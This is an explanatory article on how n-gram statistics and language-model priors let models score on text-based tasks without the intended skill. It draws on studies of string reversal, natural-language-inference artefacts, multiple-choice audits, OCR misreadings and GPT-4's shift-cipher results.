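# Uniform random symbols as a guard against shortcut learning: how language statistics confound tasks built from text

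## What are n-gram statistics, shortcuts and algorithmic tasks?

In research on neural networks, an algorithmic task is a test in which an exact procedure determines the right answer. Examples include copying, reversing or sorting a string, and adding two numbers. Researchers use these tasks to find out whether a model has learned the procedure. A good score is weaker evidence of this when the strings are ordinary text, because text is predictable and a model can get part of the answer right by producing likely text. Experimenters often use uniform random symbols instead, which are drawn independently from a fixed vocabulary, with each symbol equally likely.

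Suppose researchers ask a model to spell a list of English words backwards, and it gets most of them right. This does not yet show that the model can reverse strings, because English words are a tiny and very regular subset of possible strings. In *English Letter Frequency Counts*, Peter Norvig tallied the words in Google's scanned books and found 13,341 distinct six-letter words with at least 100,000 mentions each, which is roughly one in 23,000 of the about 309 million six-letter strings the alphabet allows. A model might get the right answers by predicting letters from common English patterns. The reverse of "nation" is "noitan", and once the model has written "noi", "t" is a good guess even without consulting the input again, because so many English words end in "-tion". The intended algorithm, meaning the procedure the designers want to test, copies the symbols from last to first, whatever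 they are. A score on English words does not show which method the model used.

Some real models do much worse than the illustrative example. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes two versions of a model with 816 million parameters, one of which had extra information about the letters in each word. Neither version reversed any English word correctly. Both kept writing the forward spelling, such as "wheat" instead of "taehw". The paper attributes the failure to a lack of algorithmic reasoning. The wrong answers are also more likely English text than the correct ones, which suggests that familiarity with English can lower a score as well as raise it.

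### A rule and a distribution

To define an algorithmic task, a designer chooses a rule *f* that assigns a correct output to every input and, separately, a distribution *D* from which to draw the inputs. A model's score is the probability that its output equals *f*(*x*) when *x* is drawn from *D*. The designer usually cares about the rule, but the score also depends on the distribution.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a study of how transformers learn, writes the reversal task out in this form. Each training sequence is

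*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, SEP, *x*ₙ, *x*ₙ₋₁, …, *x*₁

where SEP is a separator, *n* is 16, and each *x* is a uniform draw from the numbers 1 to 16. The layout of the sequence expresses the rule, and the uniform draw is the distribution. The study's copying task keeps the distribution and changes the rule, so that the second half repeats the first in the original order. There are 16¹⁶ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, of which training can cover only a sliver.

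In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) instead held the rule fixed and changed the distribution. Each of their logic puzzles, written in template English, lists some facts and if-then rules, and the task is to decide whether a further statement follows. They generated puzzles in two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements follow. In the second, they marked statements true or false at random and then picked facts and rules that fit the marks. Either method can produce every puzzle in the set, and the laws of logic are the same for both.

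They then trained BERT, an early transformer language model. After training on puzzles from the first method, it scored at least 95.5% on new puzzles from that method at every depth up to six steps of reasoning, but only 57.3% on six-step puzzles from the second. After training on the second method, it scored at least 99% on new puzzles from that method but 53% on two-step puzzles from the first, where guessing would score 50%. BERT has the capacity to solve these puzzles, since Zhang and colleagues also set its weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. They concluded that the trained model relied on statistical features of the puzzles. For example, "true" was the more common answer in the first method's puzzles whenever there were more than 40 rules, because more rules allow more statements to be proved. BERT is now small and old, but the experiment's design is still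 useful because a model that has learned the rule should still answer correctly when the distribution changes.

### N-grams and what models learn from them

For tasks built from text, the most important statistical features are n-gram statistics. An n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring symbols or words (a bigram has two, a trigram three), and n-gram statistics say how often each run occurs. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the previous *n* − 1 words and ignores everything earlier. For bigrams, the simplest estimate is a ratio of counts:

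P(*b* after *a*) = count(*ab*) / count(*a*)

One of their examples uses 9,332 queries to an old restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. The probability of "food" after "chinese" is 0.52.

The same arithmetic works on letters. This table uses counts from *English Letter Frequency Counts*:

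| Pair | Occurrences (billions) | How often the second letter follows the first | How often the first letter precedes the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| th | 100.3 | after 30% of t's | before 56% of h's |
| he | 86.7 | after 48% of h's | before 19% of e's |
| ve | 23.3 | after 62% of v's | before 5% of e's |
| ng | 26.9 | after 10% of n's | before 40% of g's |

Someone copying English text forwards can use the third column, and someone writing it backwards can use the fourth. After an "h" in reversed text, "t" is the right next letter 56% of the time. Without knowing the neighbouring letter, the best guess is "e", which is right 12.5% of the time. If the letters were uniform random symbols, every guess would be right 3.8% of the time (1 in 26), so a table of counts would not help.

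The predictions of modern language models track n-gram statistics closely, even though the models are not n-gram models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) took 1,418 snapshots of models during training and tried to predict the log-probability that each model gave to a word. They used only the word's frequency, its probability in a five-word n-gram model, and its similarity in meaning to the words around it. At the best point, early in training, these three measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. Except in the very earliest steps, they always explained at least half. The correlation does not prove that the models compute n-gram tables internally, since real text also follows n-gram statistics and any good predictor of text would partly agree with them.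 The practical consequence for a tester is much the same either way, because a model trained on text starts the task with strong biases about which symbol comes next.

### Kinds of model, and where their knowledge sits

Michaelov and colleagues saw the same pattern in several kinds of network, so changing the architecture alone does not remove it. The older experiments on copying and reversal mostly use the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, with learned gates that control what enters and leaves. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier position and uses a mechanism called attention to fetch information directly from any of them. A state space model, such as Mamba, also keeps a fixed-size summary of the past but updates it with a simpler, largely linear rule, which makes training faster. The difference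 matters for copying because a fixed-size memory has to hold the whole string before the model can repeat it.

All of these networks get information from their weights and from the input. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the knowledge that training stores in them is the same for every input. For example, the weights can store the fact that "u" usually follows "q", but a model can get the fourth symbol of a particular string only from the string itself. The weights also store the language prior, which is the model's expectation of which text is likely before it reads the input.

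In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) observed both sources of correct predictions in the Pythia family of language models. They tested the models on random sequences of tokens (words and word pieces) that matched the training text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs. The models' prediction error reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the first fall to simple statistics that the models had absorbed in training. When the error fell again, the largest model's predictions also began to improve from the beginning of a sequence to its end, which indicates that it was picking up the pattern from the sequence itself. The researchers call this evidence correlational, but it shows that a correct prediction can come from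 either source, and one cannot tell which from a single total score.

### Measuring success

Token accuracy is the share of individual symbols that are correct, and exact-match accuracy is the share of whole outputs that are correct. The two can differ widely. If the correct output is "taehw" and a model writes "wheat", only the middle letter is correct, so the model scores 20% on token accuracy and 0% on exact match. If a model gets each symbol right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will produce a perfect 16-symbol string only 44% of the time.

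Both measures need to be compared with chance, the score of blind guessing. With *V* equally likely symbols, a blind guess gets each symbol right with probability 1/*V* and a whole string of length *n* with probability 1/*V*ⁿ. In the 16-symbol reversal task, that is 6.25% for a symbol and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the string. These figures are far too low as a baseline for English text, because a guesser who knows English does much better than one who picks letters blindly. Such guesses inflate token accuracy more than exact match, because token accuracy gives credit for every letter guessed correctly. Exact match is stricter but can hide progress, because a model that reverses almost the whole string scores the same as one that writes nonsense.

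### Shortcuts and confounds

A shortcut is a rule that scores well on the test data without carrying out the intended algorithm. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement but drops to random guessing when the researchers move the shapes, because it learned to classify them by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test pictures come from the same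 distribution as the training pictures, the scores can't show whether a network uses one of these rules or recognizes the shapes.

A confound is something in a test, other than the skill being measured, that could produce the same score. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on the confound instead of the skill. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the apparent skill vanished when the experimenters controlled for smell. Odour was the confound, and following it was the shortcut. In the reversal example, the confound is the regularity of English spelling, and the shortcut is using that regularity to complete a half-written answer.

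Removing one confound can introduce another. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) compared English words with random letter strings of matched length on tasks such as counting letters and spotting palindromes. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. Larni and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. An English token contains 3.2 letters on average and a token of random text only 1.9, so the model receives random strings in smaller pieces. Most of their tasks also require a number or a yes or no, and knowing which spellings are likely in English is little help with such an answer. Results from *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark of spelling tasks, are consistent with this explanation. The models tested did at least as well on random consonants as on words in every character-level task except inverse spelling, which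 requires joining separated letters back together and where the correct answer in the ordinary version is a familiar word.

Memorising test items is different from taking a shortcut. Jurafsky and Martin use the term data contamination for test sentences that end up in the training data. A model that has only memorised those answers will fail on new items from the same distribution, while a shortcut still works on those items and fails only when the distribution changes. Usage is not fully settled, though, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves compare shortcut learning to a student who passes an exam by learning a chapter by rote.

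A model can also learn a partial solution, which carries out the intended procedure on some inputs but fails on others. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) describes an LSTM with attention that learned reversal from 800 random binary strings averaging 10 symbols. It scored 100% on validation strings but failed on strings of around 50 symbols. There are only 1,024 binary strings of length 10, so a few validation strings had probably appeared in training, but too few to explain a perfect score. Language statistics cannot explain it either, because the strings had none. Most likely, the LSTM learned a method that worked on any short string but not on long ones. Read literally, the 2020 definition would count this as a shortcut, since it fails on different data. However, the designers would need to change the lengths in training or the network itself, because making the symbols more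 random would not help. A network with a built-in stack, a last-in, first-out memory well suited to reversal, had already learned the same task and reversed the longer strings without error.

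## How can a model score well on text without the skill being tested?

The regularities of text can change a model's score in three ways. Suppose the task is to copy English words letter by letter. A model can guess from frequency alone, writing "e" when it has no other information. It can also read part of a word and fill in the rest, so that after "natio" it writes "n" without looking at the last letter. Both strategies raise the score above what the model's copying ability alone would produce. But if the string to copy is the misspelling "natoin", the same regularities may lead the model to write the more likely "nation", which lowers its score.

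### How the input and the prior combine

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, covers all three cases:

P(answer given input) ∝ P(input given answer) × P(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the input supports an answer. The second is the prior, which is how likely the answer was before the input arrived.

Suppose a smudged word could be either of two strings. The visible marks favour the rare string 4 to 1, but the common string turns up 100 times as often in ordinary text. The odds for the rare string are then

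(4 / 1) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 25

so the common string wins 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. The rare string would need support of more than 100 to 1 to come out ahead. Three independent letters that each favoured it 4 to 1 would not be enough (4³ = 64), but four would (4⁴ = 256).

If the input carries no information, it supports every answer equally, and the model answers from frequency by choosing the one with the highest prior. If the input supports several answers equally well, the model fills in whichever of them has the highest prior. The model makes a wrong correction when the input supports the right answer, but another answer's higher prior outweighs that support.

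In ordinary text, no rule would do better than following the prior, because the common string would be the true one in 25 out of 26 cases like this. But on a test that uses both strings equally often, the rare string would be right 80% of the time, so a model that kept writing the common one would usually be wrong. Whether the prior raises or lowers a score therefore depends on how closely the test's answers resemble the text the model learned from. The formula describes an ideal reasoner, and a neural network may not compute anything like it. Researchers have used simple ciphers, among other tasks, to test whether language models behave as the formula predicts.

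Belrose and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect networks to pick up such a prior early in training. They write a network's expected error as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies one statistic of the data by the network's sensitivity to it. They argue informally that the terms for simple statistics should matter first, because the coefficients of later terms shrink very fast. They also prove that for text these statistics correspond to n-gram frequencies, starting with single tokens.

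### The Children's Book Test

One early reading test measured how well a model could score using text statistics alone. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) built the Children's Book Test from 108 out-of-copyright children's books. Each question gives the model 20 consecutive sentences from a story, followed by the next sentence with a word missing. The model must choose the missing word from ten candidates, so random guessing scores 10%. The missing word is a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition, and the wrong candidates are normally words of the same type from the same passage.

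In one question, a Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that a Mr. Cropper is set against her. In the last sentence, she thinks that "Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little". The passage contains too few names to fill the list of possible answers, so the list also includes words such as "fingers" and "spite". Choosing Baxter for the right reason requires knowing who gave the warning, but the word "Mr." rules out nearly everything except Baxter and Cropper, so a model that ignored the story would still have about an even chance of answering correctly.

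Hill and colleagues compared several kinds of model with 15 native English speakers, who answered a tenth of the test questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate most frequent in the training books | 12.0 | 15.8 | 37.3 | 31.5 |
| N-gram model (five words) | 39.0 | 54.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| LSTM, last sentence only | 40.8 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
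| LSTM, story and last sentence | 41.8 | 56.0 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Memory network, story and last sentence | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| People, last sentence only | 52.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 |
| People, story and last sentence | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |

The memory network in the table stores a five-word window around each mention of a candidate in the story, then looks for the windows that best match the incomplete sentence.

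For verbs and prepositions, the n-gram model nearly matches the LSTM that read the story, and it beats the memory network by 6 to 9 points. It also beats people at prepositions, even when they have read the story. Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because several prepositions were sometimes acceptable and people preferred a less frequent one. A model that considers five words at a time can score 78% on verbs, so that score is not evidence that a model has understood the story. Removing the story changes the LSTM's score by at most two points for any type of word, so even its score depends little on the story.

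The story matters much more for names. People score almost 30 points higher when they read it, and the memory network scores 28 points higher than the n-gram model. That lead is better evidence that the network uses the story, but the network may still not comprehend it. Choosing the candidate that occurs most often in the passage scores 33.5% on names, and the memory network works by matching short phrases.

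Not every score on the test was meant to measure comprehension. The test separates word types because the wider story matters more for some than for others. It also keeps the characters' names to reward background knowledge, whereas a similar test on news articles replaces names with random markers.

### Answering with half the question missing

In natural language inference, statistics can reveal the answer even though the answer is only a label. A model receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A model that sees only the hypothesis is called a hypothesis-only baseline. Since the label describes how the two texts relate, this baseline should do no better than a model that always gives the most common label. It is one kind of partial-input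 baseline, a model that sees only part of the input and so shows what score is possible without the rest.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier of this kind, which looks only at words and word pairs. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the test items in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On two test sets from MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

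The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many relied on the same patterns. To write a true (entailed) hypothesis, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they often wrote "nobody" or said the people in the photo were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example turned dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors". Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

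Working in parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It clearly beat the most common label on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. To find the words that gave the label away, they used a ratio of counts:

P(label given word) = count(word with label) / count(word)

A model can predict a label from a single word, just as a bigram model predicts the next word. Among the SNLI sentences counted, "sleeping" occurred 108 times, and the label was contradiction in 88% of cases. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions. These links come from how the workers wrote this dataset, and a model learns them by training on it. In English generally, a sentence about sleeping is as likely to be true as many others.

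A model can succeed without the premise for more than one reason. On a dataset about the properties of people and things in a sentence, the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for models that saw both texts. Some of this came from knowledge of the world, since "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true and "The campaign was sentient" is false, whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues regard such knowledge as a legitimate part of understanding language, but consider examples that can be solved with it alone a poor test of inference. On another dataset, the network seems to have relied on bad grammar. Its creators made many of the false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words. In a manual check, only 20% of the sentences that the network correctly labelled "not entailed" were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly labelled "entailed".

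Neither result shows directly that models with access to both texts use the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by dividing the items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap supports their conclusion that such models rely heavily on the clues, although the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. The clues in the hard items also tend to point to a wrong label, so a model that follows them loses points. The 72.7% could therefore understate the best model's ability, while its overall score of 86.5% could overstate it.

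Filtering does not easily solve the problem. If a dataset's makers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear only in neutral and entailed sentences and become a clue to those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across labels, so that the words remain but no longer predict the label.

### What recent audits have found

These experiments are old, and their networks were small and built for a single task. But the artefacts have persisted, and replacing human writers with language models can make them worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4's contradictions very often described people "swimming in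 a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the 133,629 training pairs of its dataset. The three models are now old, and Proebsting and Poliak studied their raw output, which the makers of a dataset would normally filter.

In multiple-choice benchmarks, the corresponding baseline is to give the model the answer choices without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 large language models this way on three benchmarks in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Sometimes the models used a shallow cue. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. This was correct, because the missing question asked for an example of an exothermic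 reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle and was wrong.

More often, the models' written reasoning described something closer to the intended skill, such as recalling relevant facts or working out what the question was. When models on ARC guessed the question and then answered correctly, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and the researchers treat it that way. Still, the result weakens the usual inference that a high score on partial input means the benchmark is faulty.

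*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an automatic check. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the choices alone and their guess at the question does not match the real one. Models could answer 83% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from the choices alone, but the check flagged only 6%. It flagged about 12% of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 31% of HellaSwag, a test of common sense whose wrong answers came from a language model. Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten recent models, and across all 12 benchmarks the models scored about 77% on both flagged and unflagged items. Shortcuts are therefore common in some benchmarks, but there is little sign that they inflate the scores of strong models that see the whole question.

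The stricter check can also miss problems, because a model that had memorised an item could reconstruct its question from the choices without any reasoning. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. How researchers remove the question may also matter. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) replaces each token of the question with a mask symbol instead of deleting the question, so that the prompt keeps its usual layout and a change in accuracy cannot come from an unfamiliar format.

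### When the likelier answer is wrong

The clearest recent examples of wrong correction come from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into text. OCR is close to a copying task, since the right output is whatever is on the page. But many newer OCR systems are vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, so they have a language prior. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave one of these models, DeepSeek-OCR, pages with scrambled words. It read "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr" as "expected". Since "eepetadr" was a scrambling of "repeated", the second output matched neither the page nor the original text.

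They also replaced whole pages with random letters. DeepSeek-OCR compresses each page before reading it, and at the heaviest compression its precision fell from 88.0% on ordinary text to 19.8% on random letters. At the lightest of the three settings tested, it fell from 97.9% to 61.7%. Bayes' rule would predict this pattern, because a more compressed image gives weaker evidence, so the prior has more influence on the output. The images were legible. PaddleOCR-v5, an older type of system that recognizes characters in a separate step, still scored 89.5% on the random pages, a drop of only 4.9 points.

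A model's accuracy can drop on random letters for reasons other than losing the ability to guess words. Random letters split into more tokens than English does, so the model has to produce a longer output, and it has rarely seen such sequences in training. Either the length or the unfamiliarity could cause errors, even if the model never guessed a word on ordinary pages. The size of the drop therefore does not establish Liang and colleagues' conclusion that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from guessing.

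Another way to study the prior is to vary its strength and keep the text fixed. *LinguDistill* (2026) compares two vision-language models on 50 images of text that does not form real words. The model with the stronger language prior failed on 11 images, including one where it misread "PEAEC" as "peace", and the other failed on 4. The sample is small, and the language prior does not explain all of the first model's reading errors. For example, it also misread a handwritten "beer" as "6er", which is hardly more likely to appear in English.

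These corrections damage the record for historians. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (CER is the character error rate), a study of OCR on old Uruguayan documents, gives examples of models that modernise or repair spelling without flagging the change.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) describes a case in which the model Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged, so a reader could not assume that the model had corrected every mistake.

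In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the cause. They scrambled characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts, made clean images of the results, and tested five vision-language models and two traditional OCR systems on them. In Greek, scrambling raised the character error rate by 13 to 42 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for the traditional systems. Arabic showed the same pattern. Changing the order of whole words had little effect on either group.

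The models might be repairing the text, or they might simply be bad at reading unfamiliar sequences. To tell which, the researchers measured how much the image contributed to each token that three of the models produced for the Greek pages. In olmOCR's output, the image contributed less to word substitutions than to ordinary misreadings of single characters, as expected if the model's language prior had supplied the words. In Qwen3-VL-8B's output, the image contributed more to word substitutions, so that model's fluent but wrong words seem to have come from misreading the page.

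## Do large language models still do better when the right answer is likely text?

In a task made entirely of text, unlike in OCR, the model receives the exact symbols, so a wrong word cannot come from misreading an image. To test whether the language prior affects the answers, an experimenter fixes a rule that allows only one right answer for each input, then varies how likely that answer is as English. A program that carried out the rule would score the same however likely the answers were. If a model scores higher when the answers are likely text, and the inputs are otherwise comparable, the difference measures how much its language prior affects the score.

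Shift ciphers suit this design well. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13 (rot-13), "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding means moving each letter back 13 places, which is no harder when the answer is "staz" than when it is "stay".

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain why the prior might matter even when the input determines the answer. Under Bayes' rule, the prior would be irrelevant if the network could use the input to rule out every other answer. But its estimate of how well each answer fits the input is never perfect, so several answers remain possible, and the one with the highest prior probability has an advantage.

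The rule has to stay fixed because models are also better at common rules than at rare ones. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy but reached 32% for reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. When it sorted numbers, for which the two orders are similarly common, it scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending. An experiment that changed both the rule and the answers could not separate this effect from the language prior.

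### GPT-4 on likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues prepared three sets of sentences. The likely set contained 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. For the middle set, they used the language model RoBERTa to replace some words with improbable ones of the same length that still fitted the grammar. For the unlikely set, they shuffled the words of the middle set, leaving the first and last in place. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" in the likely set became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" in the middle set and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" in the unlikely set.

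They used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how probable each sentence was. GPT-2's probabilities only approximate the prior of the models under test, but the three sets differ enough in probability that the approximation should matter little. For the cipher, they also checked that the encoded inputs were about equally probable in all three sets.

They then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the tasks with a plain instruction that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

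| Task | Likely answers | Unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin back into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The gap is smallest in the last task, perhaps because even its unlikely answers were real words, such as "gamelin". In the article-swapping task, the input and the answer are nearly the same text, so an unlikely answer always comes with an unlikely input. McCoy and colleagues concluded from further experiments that the answer's probability mattered more than the input's, but they could not fully separate the two. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens, so ignorance of spelling does not explain the low scores on the letter-based tasks.

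The errors also suggest that the prior affects the output. In another test, McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences and changed one word in each to an improbable word that differed by at most two letters. Both models wrote the original sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote "own" when the answer ended in "a bridge of their owl", and it turned "otters" into "others". The input was unambiguous, because "owl" becomes "bjy" in rot-13 and "own" becomes "bja".

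GPT-4's answers were on average 68.4 single-letter edits away from the right one with a shift of 10, which is much rarer in web text than rot-13, and 3.4 edits away with rot-13. The wrong answers were often famous quotations. For a sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Bayes' rule predicts such answers when the input gives almost no usable evidence.

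A general preference for common English does not explain every error. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision", although "decision" is the more common word. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and so made related words more likely. The relevant prior therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording.

The prior probably raises GPT-4's accuracy on the cipher when the answer is likely and lowers it when the answer is unlikely. The model's accuracy without the prior could therefore lie anywhere between 13% and 51%.

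*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a journal version of the same work, added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect for every model on every task, except for Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it scored zero in every condition, and Claude 3 on acronyms. The models also counted the words in a list more accurately when the total was a common number, with peaks at multiples of 10. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its cipher scores, but it still did better when the answer was more probable.

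McCoy and colleagues argue that unlikely answers are harder for these models, not that the models cannot produce them. They did not test people on the same tasks. They expect people to be less sensitive to probability, but note that people also find likely sentences easier to process.

### Where the prior enters a chain of reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To solve a cipher, it can decode one letter per line and then join the letters, so its prior over text should have little effect on the answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*.

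They used single words of seven letters and two tokens each, so neither length nor the number of tokens could explain a difference in scores. To measure how likely a word *w* was, they again used GPT-2:

log P(*w*) = log P(The word is "*w*") − log P(The word is ")

They sorted the words into five bins by this score. The top bin contains ordinary words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the bottom bin contains letter strings such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 decoded 100 words from each bin at each of the 25 possible shifts, for a total of 12,500 items.

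With a plain instruction, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. When it wrote out the letters, it averaged 32%. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

Prabhakar and colleagues wanted to separate three influences on the letter version. Each should leave a different pattern:

- **Probability.** If the language prior matters, likely words should do better than unlikely ones at the same shift.
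- **Memorisation.** If the model relies on ciphers that it saw in training, accuracy should jump at a shift of 13, by far the most common in web text.
- **Noisy reasoning.** If the model steps through the alphabet and sometimes slips, accuracy should fall as the number of steps rises. Moving back 25 places gives the same letter as moving forward one, so a shift of *s* needs min(*s*, 26 − *s*) steps.

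A shift of 13 needs the most steps, so noisy reasoning predicts the lowest score there, while memorisation predicts a peak. GPT-4 showed signs of all three influences. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, except for a jump at 13. It was also much more accurate when the answer was a likely word than an unlikely one. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 followed similar trends.

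To test the influences together, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer from several measurements at once:

log-odds(correct) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · input log-probability + *b*₂ · output log-probability + *b*₃ · frequency of the shift + *b*₄ · *s* + *b*₅ · min(*s*, 26 − *s*)

Output probability, shift frequency and both measures of shift size had statistically significant effects (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). With thousands of items, even a small effect can be significant, so the raw scores give a better idea of how large an effect is. For rot-13, accuracy was 70% in the bin with the most likely outputs and 26% in the bin with the least likely.

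Because the model wrote out its letters, the researchers could also compare them with its final answer. If the letters were S, T, A, Z, the answer should be "staz", but a model might write "stay" instead. Across the shifts, the final answers were generally less accurate than the letters, especially for unlikely words. Their counts for two ciphers show that the prior can also help. Each row below covers 100 words.

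| Cipher and words | All letters right | Final answer right | Wrong letters, right answer | Right letters, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13, likely | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| Rot-13, unlikely | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |
| Rot-4, likely | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| Rot-4, unlikely | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |

For rot-13, GPT-4 got every letter right for 16 words in each group, but its final answers were right for 70 of the likely words and 26 of the unlikely ones. The difference arose when the model combined the letters into a word. In that step, it corrected many faulty chains when the answer was a real word, and it sometimes introduced errors after a perfect chain when the answer was not. The count of perfect chains doesn't distinguish one wrong letter from seven, so the letters may still have been closer to correct for the likely words.

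GPT-4 got 19 unlikely rot-13 words right despite writing wrong letters while working them out, but did so for only one unlikely rot-4 word. The language prior cannot explain the rot-13 results, since a model would not guess a word like "xcbrouw" from its knowledge of English. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that because GPT-4 is familiar with rot-13, it can also decode a word directly, even when the letters it wrote are wrong.

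### Reasoning models and the evidence since 2024

Besides training o1 to predict text, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version, o1-preview, on four of the earlier tasks: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, article swapping and word reversal. It usually did better than the older models, but the probability of the answer still affected its performance on all four. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, compared with 13% and 51% for GPT-4. The gap was therefore 45 points for o1-preview and 38 for GPT-4.

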